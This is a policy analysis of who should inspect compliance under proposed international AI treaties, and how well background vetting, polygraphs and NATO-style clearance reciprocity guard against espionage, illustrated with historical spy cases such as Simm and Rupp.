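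A state's own inspectors are more useful for physical evidence. B's officials could count chips, read power meters or check that the tested model has the same digital fingerprint as the one A declared. These tasks resemble the work at the Votkinsk gate. B could believe the results because they came from its own people, and A would reveal little about how the model works.

### Who the inspectors are in draft AI treaties

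*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft relies heavily on national inspectors. It proposes a coalition under an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. A technical body with its own Director-General would coordinate the checks, and either country could veto its decisions.

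The draft limits training by computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. The technical body's staff would examine all the training code and data under supervision, and a log would record who had looked at what. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices.

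These inspectors would have much more power than their predecessors at Votkinsk, who measured shipments and wrote a factual monthly report. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Each would also have reason to study the other side's code closely, and the ban on removing data would not stop them from sharing what they remembered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

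The draft makes some allowance for secrecy by permitting more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security. It also provides for American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, and for interviews with researchers, which the researchers' home government may supervise. Scher and colleagues argue that parallel checks by the two countries would give each the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible and without hampering its existing intelligence work.

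The draft also has something close to a training trigger, because the technical body can order a pause in training if monitoring shows worrying capabilities. Its staff would then be reading the same kind of evidence as the twelve assessors, and either government could veto their decision. The article that sets up the body has rules for appointing and recalling the Director-General but none for choosing or vetting anyone else.

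Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI offer a more international version on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article III of their draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member Executive Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no single country would have a veto. The agency would also have a permanent secretariat, for which the draft cites two precedents, the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. This article, too, does not cover vetting of the secretariat's staff.

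For challenge inspections, Article X of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines the two models. Agency officials carry out the inspection, but both the accused state and the requesting state must approve them. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours, which leaves no time to dispute individual inspectors, so the agency would keep lists of inspectors whom the states had already approved. These would resemble the INF lists, except that the inspectors would work for the agency. They would have to protect the host's secrets and tell the Executive Council only what concerns the treaty, whereas INF inspectors had no such duty towards their own governments.

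Approval by both sides would give the result more credibility, but it could leave nobody to send. A state that plans to cheat can reject the most capable candidates while the lists are being drawn up and cite their politics as the reason. Unlike New START, the article does not specify grounds for refusal.

The book's draft treats information that states gather for themselves as a key source, in addition to the work of the agency's staff. It forbids states to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of surveillance when these operate lawfully. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in past agreements, all bilateral. Including one in a worldwide AI treaty would be new, but it would let governments check some of the agency's findings without joining its inspections.

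### The case for each model

National inspectors are quicker to organise. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, about five weeks after signing the INF Treaty, and carried out its first inspections that year. A government can call on people it has already vetted, and it is more likely to believe them than strangers. These advantages matter if the first AI agreement has only two parties and they want to begin within months. There might also be no international secretariat for foreign spies to infiltrate.

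The weakness of using each state's own inspectors is that the two national teams may disagree. American and Soviet inspectors could measure a missile with a tape and both sign the result. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. If state A's experts say that a model has crossed the trigger and state B's say that it has not, each government will probably believe its own. Other states that must also stop training would have to choose a side without access to the evidence.

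An international team is better placed to settle that kind of dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Members of an international team can discuss the same transcript and give one set of reasons, while national teams might each hold back what they know. The team can also include experts from states with no advanced AI companies, who would have less to gain from learning elicitation methods.

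An international team cannot treat all its assessors as spies and hide the decisive evidence from them, because they need that evidence to reach a sound verdict. Once they have it, though, one disloyal member could pass it to a government whose own officials would have been kept away from it by escorts. An international agency would therefore need to vet its staff more thoroughly than the host countries vetted inspectors under the INF Treaty, while competing with AI companies for the same specialists.

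For a training trigger, using both national inspectors and international staff is probably the sensible choice. National inspectors could check the chips, confirm the model's identity and watch A's staff run the tests. A small international team would read the transcripts and elicitation methods, and judge whether the model had crossed the trigger. This would limit the demanding vetting to the people who need it most. The agency would also have to recruit and vet the international team before any dispute began, because 21 days would barely be enough to check their references.

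## What a background investigation checks and how well it predicts betrayal

An international agency whose staff read dangerous transcripts would probably begin with the methods states use to vet people for their most secret posts. A high-level background investigation can take months and cover most of a person's adult life. It establishes fairly well who someone is and what they have done, but there is only weak evidence that it can predict whether they will pass secrets to a government or a newspaper years later.

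### The steps of an investigation

Suppose the trigger panel wants a biologist from a third state, and her government investigates her much as the United States investigates candidates for a Top Secret clearance. She first fills in a questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and trouble with the police, which gives investigators claims to check. In the United States a deliberate false answer is a crime, so a government that cannot prove spying may still be able to prosecute the lie.

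Investigators then compare the form with birth, immigration, university, employment and court records, and search police and intelligence files for her name. These checks can expose a false identity, an invented degree or a hidden conviction. They reveal much less about someone who has a genuine career and has not yet done anything wrong.

Credit reports and tax records show whether a candidate is in debt or lives beyond her salary. Debt is a well-documented warning sign. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a report for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Herbig found that debt helped cause the espionage in 30 to 40 percent of cases in each of three periods since 1947. Unexplained wealth is a less useful sign because spying often pays nothing. In an update, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), Herbig reports that 68 percent of the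 spies who began after 1990 received no money.

Questions about foreign ties cover relatives abroad, foreign partners, property, business interests and second passports. Investigators rely on the candidate to disclose much of this. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command with a very high clearance, began an affair in 2011 with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he listed her on the form under a masculine version of her name.

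Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in records, such as heavy drinking, a grudge against an employer or a habit of ignoring rules. Investigators talk to the candidate and to people who know her, including colleagues, neighbours and former partners. They may hear something important and still misjudge it. Ana Belen Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for at least 16 years. Her colleagues noticed her scorn for American policy towards Cuba, and security officials looked into concerns about her attitudes several times but decided in her favour each time. Most officials who disagree with a policy are not disloyal, and an agency that treated every critic as a suspect would lose many good analysts.

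Some American agencies add a polygraph test, in which an examiner records heart rate and other bodily responses while the candidate answers questions. The test can raise suspicion about a candidate, and it also leads some candidates to admit things that no investigator had found.

Finally, an official called an adjudicator weighs the file against 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Executive Order 12968 requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, even though this means refusing some trustworthy people. Agencies continue to check people after clearing them, so approval is not final.

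The guidelines describe a reliable employee. Herbig writes that the American system exists to supply staff who meet the 13 criteria, not to identify spies. She thinks the criteria help filter out people likely to cause security problems but cannot predict who will become a spy. Many spies had debts, drinking problems or foreign attachments, but so did a great many cleared people who never betrayed anything.

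### What is known about American spies

The research centre began collecting espionage cases in 1986, the year after the arrest of John Walker, a US Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. Herbig's 2008 report covers 173 Americans, and her 2017 report covers 209 whose espionage began between 1947 and 2015. The cases come mostly from press reports, books and court documents, and include people who defected or died before trial if the evidence against them was clear.

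Only some of the 209 spies are useful for judging vetting, because 62 had no security clearance when they began spying. Another 138 had one, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Those without a clearance most often worked with an accomplice who had access, while others passed unclassified material, relied on memories of an earlier job or stole documents. Among those who began after 1990, 43 percent had no clearance. No background investigation would have stopped a spy's wife from copying out his notes, as Gwendolyn Myers did for her husband, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba.

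Most of these spies approached a foreign government themselves. Of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an undated training paper for the US Defense Security Service, Heuer looks at Americans with security clearances who were arrested as spies over a 20-year period. About 75 percent of them either volunteered or joined through a close friend who had volunteered. Investigators who looked only for contact with a foreign intelligence service would therefore have missed many future spies.

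Motives are harder to establish. In 2008 Herbig reported that divided loyalties were the sole motive for 57 percent of recent spies and money for only 7 percent. Those percentages exclude people with several motives, and the 7 percent was one person, so they are based on about 14 cases. In the 2017 report, money was the most common motive among people who had begun spying since 1990, at 28 percent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. The later group was larger and the two reports sort motives differently, so this is not necessarily a reversal. Still, an agency that had redesigned its vetting around the 2008 figures would have had reason to reconsider by 2017.

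### Before or after the clearance

A better investigation might catch people who already mean to betray their country when they apply, but even a faultless one could find nothing on those who get the idea later. Herbig's data do not show how many spies belong to each group. She recorded when people started spying and what clearance they held at the time, neither of which establishes when they decided to spy.

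Specialists tend to think, based on experience rather than counts of cases, that spies usually form the intention to spy after they pass vetting. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) treats applicants who hide a plan to spy as less common than employees whose circumstances make spying attractive. NOIR4USA, a website that presents the work of the psychiatrist David Charney, similarly describes most spies as trustworthy when they passed their checks.

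Earl Pitts joined the FBI in 1983 and was discontented by 1985. In 1987 the bureau transferred him to New York, where his salary left him with a two-hour commute and growing credit card debts. Within months, he offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency. A check of his finances in 1983 would not have found these debts, because he built them up later.

Some wider evidence supports this pattern. Herbig found that 57 of the 173 people in her 2008 report, or 33 percent, had gone through a personal crisis in the six to eight months before they tried to spy. The crises included divorce, a death and the start of a new relationship. Information was missing for many of the others, so the true share may be higher. Without a comparison group, the figure does not establish that crises cause espionage. Many loyal employees get divorced or lose a parent in any eight-month period, and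 Heuer himself notes that such stress is common.

An article on the psychology of espionage published by the CIA lists three conditions for becoming a spy: a troubled personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity. An investigation before appointment is best suited to detecting a troubled personality, and can do little about a crisis that has not happened yet. The employer creates the opportunity by giving someone access, so it has more control over that condition than over the other two.

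A minority of spies intend to betray secrets before they have access to them. Cuba's intelligence service recruited Marta Rita Velazquez while she was a graduate student in 1983, and she recruited Ana Montes, a fellow student, the following year. Both then built careers in the American government. The same service told Gwendolyn Myers's husband to look for work that would give him access to secrets. In 1985 Edward Buchanan, a trainee in the US Air Force, offered to sell secrets that he did not yet have, and planned to start spying once his clearance came through.

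Planted agents may be the main danger to an international panel even if they are rare among American spies. A government employs so many people that a foreign intelligence service cannot know years ahead which ones will handle a particular secret. But an agency that prepares a small list of biologists and machine learning specialists for a future trigger dispute gives rival states a clear target and time to prepare. A state could approach a promising doctoral student a decade before she applies and ask her to do nothing suspicious in the meantime.

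### European convictions

Research on European spies is more recent. In *Espionage by Europeans*, Jonsson (2024) applied the methods of the large American studies to court convictions between 2010 and 2021, partly because earlier work consisted mainly of single cases from English-speaking countries. The study behind that article, summarised in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), identified 62 people involved in infiltration or insider espionage, 42 of whom were convicted during the period.

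A newer study from the same agency, *Spies Among Us* (2026), by Lindskog and colleagues, examines 70 cases of people convicted between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, Russia was the main instigator, and the threat now includes networks and people who carry out a single task. The most common method was photographing subjects that ranged from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. Photographing a train from a public road doesn't require a clearance, so cases like this are not evidence of whether vetting works. They also suggest that a rival state might find it easier to pay someone to watch the panel's building, or follow its members home, than to place an agent among them.

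British work on insiders uses a still broader category. The UK's former Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) collected cases of insiders who harmed their organisations. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* groups most of the computer cases into help for outside hackers, removal of sensitive information, illegal searches of records, sabotage and fraud. An accounts clerk who steals money and a scientist who copies a transcript for a foreign state would both count as insiders, so figures for the whole group would be a poor guide to cases like the scientist's.

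### People who leak to the public

A CIA paper on the psychology of leaking helps explain why an investigation designed to find spies can miss leakers. Most leakers receive no money, and journalists do not usually manage them over long periods as an intelligence officer would.

Too few leakers are known to support a reliable profile. Herbig found seven instances since 1990 in which people passed or tried to pass information to other Americans, usually journalists. That count depends on official policy, because the US government began prosecuting leaks on an unprecedented scale only in 2009, and many earlier leakers would never have entered a database of espionage cases.

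The best-known American leakers, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, both held clearances. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, sent classified information about detainees to a legal group trying to defend them. A credit report would not reveal a wish to help detainees. Past mishandling of secrets might be a better warning, and one of the 13 guidelines covers it, but investigators can't check for it in a university biologist who has never worked with secrets.

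Moral conviction is also difficult to screen for because both spies and good assessors can have it. Montes took large risks for Cuba and told the court that she had felt morally obliged to help it. An international panel needs people who will follow their own judgement when their government wants a different answer, but some of them may also follow it when the panel tells them to keep quiet. Screening out everyone with a record of defying authority might reduce leaks, but it would leave the panel with assessors who are easier to pressure.

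### The polygraph and its 10,000 employees

Scientists have studied the polygraph more closely than any other part of vetting. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used it to screen staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for that use. Fear of not being believed can raise a liar's heart rate, but that fear, or ordinary nerves about the test, can also raise an honest person's.

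Polygraph results are harder to interpret in screening than in the investigation of a specific incident. Someone accused of taking a particular file home yesterday knows whether they did it, but screening questions have to be general, such as whether a person has ever revealed secrets without permission. An honest employee may worry about a half-remembered remark at a dinner party and react strongly, and examiners have no agreed standard for what counts as a yes. Testing job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to predict future spying from past conduct that may have been quite different.

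The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate how accurate polygraph tests are. All of the studies tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four simulated screening. The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. The one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants was flawed, and the Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

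Researchers measure the accuracy of such a test on an index from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. The National Research Council reports a median of 0.86 in the laboratory studies. The Council then generously assumed 0.90 and imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. The result depends on how suspicious a reading must be before the examiner fails someone.

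| Result | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The strict test catches eight of the ten spies, but security officers would have to investigate 1,606 employees to find them, or about 200 for each spy. The lenient test passes nearly all the loyal staff, but it also passes eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9 percent that would be classified correctly by passing everybody.

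Trained spies may beat the polygraph more often than these figures suggest. The Council found that some people can beat the test under laboratory conditions by controlling their thoughts or bodies, and it was most worried about adversaries with the resources to learn how. Cuban intelligence included practice polygraph tests in the training it gave Velazquez and Montes when they travelled secretly to Cuba in 1985.

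The polygraph has sometimes helped. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Russia since June 1994, did not pass a routine test in October 1995. That led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. This is close to the only screening use the Council would accept, in which a bad result starts a detailed inquiry but does not decide anyone's career. One success among an unknown number of tests cannot show how often the method works. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

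### Why nobody knows how accurate vetting is

To test whether a full background investigation predicts betrayal, a government would have to record every vetting decision, give access to everyone, including the people it wanted to reject, and wait perhaps 20 years. No government would do that with real secrets. Polygraphs are easier to test because researchers can tell volunteers to lie and see whether an examiner notices.

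Rejected candidates work somewhere else, so an agency that turns down a man because he gambles never finds out whether he would have sold a document. There is no way to tell whether the agency averted a threat, as it believes, or treated him unjustly, as he believes.

Undetected spies distort the results in the other direction because they look like successes, and nobody knows how many there are. Montes would have counted as a success until 2001. Herbig's 2008 report charts how many known American spies were active each year, with a peak in 1985, but she warns that the chart may reflect prosecutions more than espionage. Jonsson regards the 42 convictions in his study as the tip of an iceberg, and a researcher interviewed in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* uses the same image.

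An investigation that looks thorough may deter a would-be spy from applying, but no one will record that decision. An agency with no known spies might have excellent vetting, but it might also be bad at detecting spies or have no secrets that anyone wants.

Known cases are also rare, which makes it harder to judge how well vetting works. By 2007, Herbig had found 126 spies who held or had held clearances, among the millions of people the United States had given access over six decades. Even if only one million people had been given access, the known rate would be about one in 8,000. If a vetting system became twice as good or twice as bad, the change might take decades to show up in the number of arrests.

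### A thousand candidates

In an invented example of reasonably good vetting, an agency considers 1,000 candidates, five of whom are hostile, meaning they already intend to pass secrets to someone. Vetting flags 60 percent of the hostile candidates and 5 percent of the others, and the agency rejects everyone it flags. These rates are guesses, since no study has measured the real ones. They roughly match a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is as generous an assumption as the Council made for the polygraph.

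The agency rejects three of the five hostile candidates and about 50 of the 995 honest ones, so about 50 of the roughly 53 people it turns away are honest. Two of the roughly 947 people it accepts are hostile, which lowers the hostile share from 0.5 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the panel of twelve were chosen at random from the accepted group, it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including at least one hostile member, compared with almost 6 percent without vetting.

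That is a real improvement, but it depends on hostile candidates being rare. A trigger panel could attract far more of them than an ordinary government office. If states nominate the candidates and some want an agent on the panel, perhaps one candidate in five would be hostile, and the same vetting would produce very different results.

| Outcome | Ordinary pool | Targeted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile candidates among 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
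| Hostile candidates rejected | 3 | 120 |
| Honest candidates rejected | About 50 | 40 |
| Hostile share of those accepted | About 0.2% | About 9.5% |
| Chance of at least one hostile member among twelve | About 2.5% | About 70% |

Rejections are much fairer in the targeted pool, where three-quarters of the people turned away are hostile, but the resulting panel is much less safe. Vetting lets through 40 percent of hostile candidates and 95 percent of honest ones, so in both pools the odds that an accepted candidate is hostile are about 42 percent of what they were before vetting. If the odds start high, they remain high, so the agency would gain more from controlling who enters the pool than from modestly improving the investigation.

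A second check might help. In the ordinary pool, adding an independent test with the same accuracy would leave fewer than one hostile candidate in every 1,000 accepted. But two checks are seldom independent. If a foreign service has prepared a student to give convincing answers in an interview, her questionnaire will probably be convincing too, and the second check may pass her for the same reasons as the first. The Council saw good theoretical grounds for combining several methods, as doctors do when they follow a cheap test with a better one, but it found no serious research on whether this works for security screening.

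### Deterrence, easy targets and false alarms

One can accept these figures and still support vetting, because some people who might have spied will not apply, and others will admit to past misconduct because they believe the investigators would find it anyway. The Council thought that even the polygraph probably had some value of this kind. This benefit depends on candidates believing that the test works, so even an inaccurate test could provide it as long as they do not learn that it is inaccurate.

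Vetting also removes people whom a foreign service could easily recruit. A candidate with large gambling debts and a hidden criminal record is an obvious target for bribery or blackmail. Herbig's figures are consistent with screening excluding such people. In the 1980s, 41 percent of American spies were known to have misused drugs, compared with only one of the 37 who began between 1990 and 2007. She suggests that the spread of drug testing may explain the fall, though some of it could also be because spies were older on average and less likely to be junior soldiers. Espionage still continued. A rival that cannot recruit an addict has to find or prepare someone with a cleaner background, which takes time and money, but Cuba showed that a small state can readily do it.

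Wrongly rejecting honest candidates would harm an AI panel more than a large government department. A department that wrongly rejects 5 percent of its applicants can usually hire others. If only 40 biologists in the world had the right experience and were willing to serve on the panel, the same error rate would exclude two of them. A polygraph as strict as the one in the Council's example would exclude about six, and one of those might be the only person who knows the pathogen in question.

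Some people are also more likely than others to trigger false alarms. The Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to a stigmatised group, or whom others already suspect, may react to a polygraph in ways that look deceptive. A scientist from State B could easily fit both descriptions when the examiner is from State A.

Three of the 13 American guidelines for background checks deal directly with foreign connections. The case for them draws on Herbig's database of offenders, in which about half of the Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2007 had foreign business or professional connections, and 35 percent were naturalised citizens, up from roughly 20 percent in earlier periods. Because the database has no comparable information about loyal staff, it cannot show how much a relative in Shanghai or a degree from Moscow adds to the risk. Convictions may also reflect where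 investigators chose to look.

Almost everyone an international agency wanted to hire would have foreign ties. Scientists often study in one country, work in a second and marry someone from a third. If the agency rejected anyone with a connection to a rival state, it would exclude every candidate from that state and many of the people who understand both sides. It would learn more by asking whether a particular government pays the candidate or could threaten her family than by asking where she was born.

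## Accepting another state's clearance

An international agency with no investigators of its own could ask each candidate's government to vet them and then accept the result, an arrangement called reciprocity. NATO depends on reciprocity whenever staff from different member states read the same secrets. It has also failed badly there, because a Russian spy issued Estonia's clearance certificates for more than two years.

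### How NATO uses national clearances

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets minimum standards that bind every member. If NATO hires a Dutch biologist for a post that involves secret material, the Dutch national security authority investigates her and decides whether to clear her. The authority is responsible to foreign partners for the clearances it grants. If it clears her, it confirms the clearance to NATO through official channels. She may carry the confirmation herself only in exceptional circumstances.

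When NATO accepts a Dutch clearance, the standard confirmation is a short form giving the person's name, date and place of birth, nationality, the government that cleared them, the highest level of classified information they may see, and an expiry date. It has a space for remarks but no section for what the investigators found. NATO's security office therefore relies on the Dutch conclusion and need not learn of any worries the investigators had about, for example, the person's debts or a brother in Minsk.

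National authorities must weigh 14 elements of a person's character and circumstances, most of which resemble the 13 American guidelines. They include ties to foreign states that may threaten NATO or its members, and the chance that someone could pressure the candidate through her relatives. A second nationality does not automatically disqualify her, even if the other country is outside NATO, and debts may not either if her loyalty and reliability are otherwise undisputed. Two authorities could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same file and both comply with the directive.

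The minimum investigation depends on the level of secrecy. COSMIC TOP SECRET is NATO's highest.

| Requirement | NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET | COSMIC TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| Period investigated (or since age 18, if shorter) | At least 5 years | At least 10 years, or 7 with interviews |
| Checks | Questionnaire, identity and nationality, security and criminal records | The same, plus finances, education, employment, military service and interviews |
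| Longest validity | 10 years | 7 years |

Renewal draws on information that was not available for the first investigation. The NATO body sends the home authority its record of the employee's conduct. The home authority can also ask the country where she works, and any other NATO country where she has lived, to search their files. If her clearance expires before the review ends, NATO may let her keep working if it accepts the risk and reconsiders the decision every six months.

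If NATO suspects her, it reports its concerns to the Dutch authority, which decides whether she keeps the clearance. Once that authority suspends or revokes it, NATO must deny her access to classified material. But the head of each NATO body decides who gets access there, so NATO should also be able to keep documents from someone whose clearance is still valid. An AI agency would need the same power, because it might suspect an assessor whose government insisted that she was loyal.

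NATO makes exceptions for people it cannot do without. An interpreter without the right clearance, even one from outside the alliance, may work on specific documents up to COSMIC TOP SECRET if the task requires a native speaker. A senior official must justify this in writing, and the interpreter cannot use most classified computer systems. The trigger panel could adopt a similar rule for the only available expert on a particular pathogen. This would be riskier, since that expert would understand the most dangerous material in the file better than anyone else present.

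### From the British biologist to the EU official

Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), a Briton employed directly by an international body cannot apply for her own clearance. Her employer must confirm that the job requires access to material marked CONFIDENTIAL or above, and the clearance request must fall under an existing security agreement or understanding with the UK.

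NATO and other defence bodies apply for clearance through an online account. A civilian body, such as the European Space Agency, emails a letter and a form to the UK's national security authority in the Cabinet Office, which passes them to the Foreign Office. The applicant then has 30 days to complete her own form. Clearance for international SECRET material takes about a month. Clearance for TOP SECRET typically takes three to six months and also requires an interview. Applicants who live abroad should normally expect to return to the UK for it, according to UK Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances*.

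A new AI agency could not use this route until it had an agreement with the UK. Even then, it would struggle to build a roster of experts to call on in future disputes. The UK refuses speculative vetting, so the agency could not ask it to clear 40 biologists because some might be needed later. It also could not wait for a dispute before asking, because the panel's 21 days would end long before the higher clearance came through. The agreement would therefore have to treat a place on the roster as a job that needs a clearance.

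The UK also makes the employer responsible for watching staff after they pass, because a clearance describes a person only at the time of the investigation. But the agency, which sees the biologist every day, has not read her government's file on her past. If she suddenly paid off a large mortgage, the agency might notice but not know that she had been close to bankruptcy two years earlier.

EU institutions depend on member states in much the same way. The main texts are Council Decision 2013/488/EU and Commission Decision 2015/443. The Council's secretariat sends an official's questionnaire to the security authority of her home country. If the authority vouches for her, the secretariat decides whether to authorise access. In 2022 the European Commission proposed common information security rules for all EU institutions, under which member states would still carry out the security investigations.

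One national investigation can therefore give a person access to both organisations' files. In the UK, the same clearance supports access to NATO, EU and other partners' secrets. This saves work, but one mistake by a national authority can expose all these partners' secrets.

### Herman Simm, who issued the certificates

When Herman Simm became Estonia's national security authority in June 2004, a few months after the country joined NATO, he had been working for Russia's foreign intelligence service since 1995. He exchanged secret documents with NATO and the EU, and issued certificates to Estonian officials who needed to read such documents. His duties also included signing agreements with partner countries on protecting classified information, according to The Baltic Times' *Simm gets 12 years for treason*.

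The fullest public account of Simm's case is the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*. Simm spent 25 years in the Soviet police and became a trusted contact of the KGB in 1985. After independence he rose to lead the Estonian police, but he lost that post in May 1995 and joined the Defence Ministry in August. He was bitter about his dismissal and wanted both recognition and money. A former KGB officer living in Estonia as a businessman recruited him in 1995.

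The Security Police had ten days to vet him and found no reason to refuse clearance. They could not check his name against a list of KGB agents because, unlike in Latvia and Lithuania, no such lists remained in Estonia. The law also required them to justify any refusal with evidence that he could challenge in court. A long career in the Soviet police was not proof of treason, and excluding everyone with such a past would have deprived a new state of many experienced officials.

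Later checks also failed to expose Simm. Withers reported in *Simm had security clearance in 2007* (2008) that Estonia's interior minister, Jüri Pihl, said Simm had passed "very serious checks" as recently as the first half of 2007 and that NATO partners had also examined him exhaustively. NATO experts had inspected and approved Estonia's system for protecting secrets before the country joined. Such an inspection can establish that safes lock and that officials follow procedures, which Simm did well. The Security Police describe him as careful, punctual and demanding.

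The Security Police say in their defence that Russia had not recruited Simm when they checked him. That may be true of the check before he joined the ministry. But by their own account he was collecting secrets for Russia from the summer of 1995, before his top secret access began on 29 November that year. The defence cannot apply to the 2007 result either.

Counterintelligence eventually caught Simm. According to the Warsaw Institute's *Baltic Monitor*, one of his Russian handlers led Western services to him. A government source told Withers that Estonia had known for some time that it had a spy, but not who it was. The Security Police opened a criminal case in May 2008 and kept Simm under surveillance until they arrested him in September. They also thanked members of the public who had reported approaches by his second handler, a Russian officer posing as a Portuguese citizen.

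By then Simm had collected at least 362 classified documents belonging to foreign states and international organisations, 33 of them marked secret. RFE/RL (2019) repeated Der Spiegel's account that a classified 141-page NATO report called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. In February 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

It is less clear what changed. The Security Police wrote that Estonia would have to reassess or rebuild many of its security systems. In January 2009 they took over vetting for the armed forces, but they do not present this as a response to Simm. NATO's 2020 directive still relies on each national authority to certify its own citizens and contains no extra check on the people who run those authorities. An AI agreement could require a second state to vet whoever signs the certificates, but if Pihl was right about NATO's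 checks on Simm, even that might not have exposed him.

### Rainer Rupp, already an agent when he arrived

Simm had been a KGB contact long before Russia recruited him, but Rainer Rupp was already a fully trained spy when he joined NATO. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, recruited him in late 1967, when he was a 22-year-old West German student active in anti-establishment politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994) reports that a man at the next table helped him when he was 50 pfennigs short of the price of a bowl of goulash. The man later took him to East Berlin, where Rupp signed a pledge to work for the Stasi. About eight years later, Rupp joined the economics unit at NATO headquarters in Brussels with a West German security clearance.

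NATO already required clearance for people whose work involved material marked CONFIDENTIAL or above. Public accounts of the trial leave out what Rupp's investigators checked, so readers can't tell whether the investigators did their job badly. They may have known about his student politics, which he shared with many young West Germans who never spied, but they evidently did not find the pledge or his training.

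Today's minimum rules might have missed them too. Neither the five-year investigation for NATO SECRET nor the seven-year one for COSMIC TOP SECRET would have reached back to the meeting where a stranger lent a student some change. A ten-year investigation would have covered that meeting, but a check of court and employment records would probably not have revealed it.

Between 1977 and 1989, Rupp checked out 1,737 documents and photographed them at home. Some were COSMIC TOP SECRET, and they included plans for using nuclear weapons in a war. His British wife, Ann-Christine, who had worked as a secretary at the British military mission in Brussels, helped him until 1980. The 2020 directive lets investigators consider a candidate's family where national law allows it. Doing so might have helped catch the couple, but each could also have seemed safer because the other had an apparently respectable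 career.

Stasi files, not a later vetting review, exposed Rupp. By 1990, after East Germany collapsed, West German officials knew from the files that someone code-named Topaz had spied inside NATO. They could not identify him until 1993, when Germany obtained files that Stasi officers had hidden. Der Spiegel credited the CIA with recovering them. Rupp received a 12-year sentence in 1994. Any later change in NATO's clearance rules is difficult to connect to his case, which the directive does not mention.

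Allies can compensate for some failures of vetting by sharing what their spies and codebreakers learn. In a study for Germany's Federal Archives, Müller-Enbergs describes an earlier East German source, Renée Kranick, who worked in NATO's information department in Paris from 1962. West German counterintelligence broke her East German controllers' radio code and alerted the French, who arrested her, her husband and their two contacts in 1965. Rivals that accepted each other's clearances would lack this protection, because few governments would reveal to a rival that they had broken a code in order to expose one of its employees.

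### What makes a foreign certificate worth having

NATO's rule for outsiders lists some of the conditions for trusting a foreign clearance. A member state may show NATO secrets to a citizen of a non-member country who serves in the member's own armed forces or government. The member state must be willing to share similar secrets of its own with that country, and it must have enough legal control to punish a leak. The person must have passed vetting as rigorous as a NATO national's. Simm's case suggests that allies also need a way to check a partner's vetting system and impose consequences when it fails.

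Whether one state can rely on another's clearance depends most on whether they agree about the adversary. A Dutch official who secretly works for Russia endangers Norway as well as the Netherlands, so Dutch investigators have good reason to find him. The United States and China have no such shared interest, because each spies on the other. They do share some enemies, so a Chinese certificate that a biologist has no links to terrorists would be of some use to Washington, but it would not be evidence that she would keep an American company's elicitation methods from Beijing.

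The states also need comparable records and honest answers to each other's questions. If a scientist grew up in Wuhan and took a doctorate in California, China and the United States could each search their own records, but neither could tell whether the other's report was complete. Estonia's missing KGB lists left a gap even though its investigators had good reason to fill it. A government that wanted to place an agent could create such a gap deliberately.

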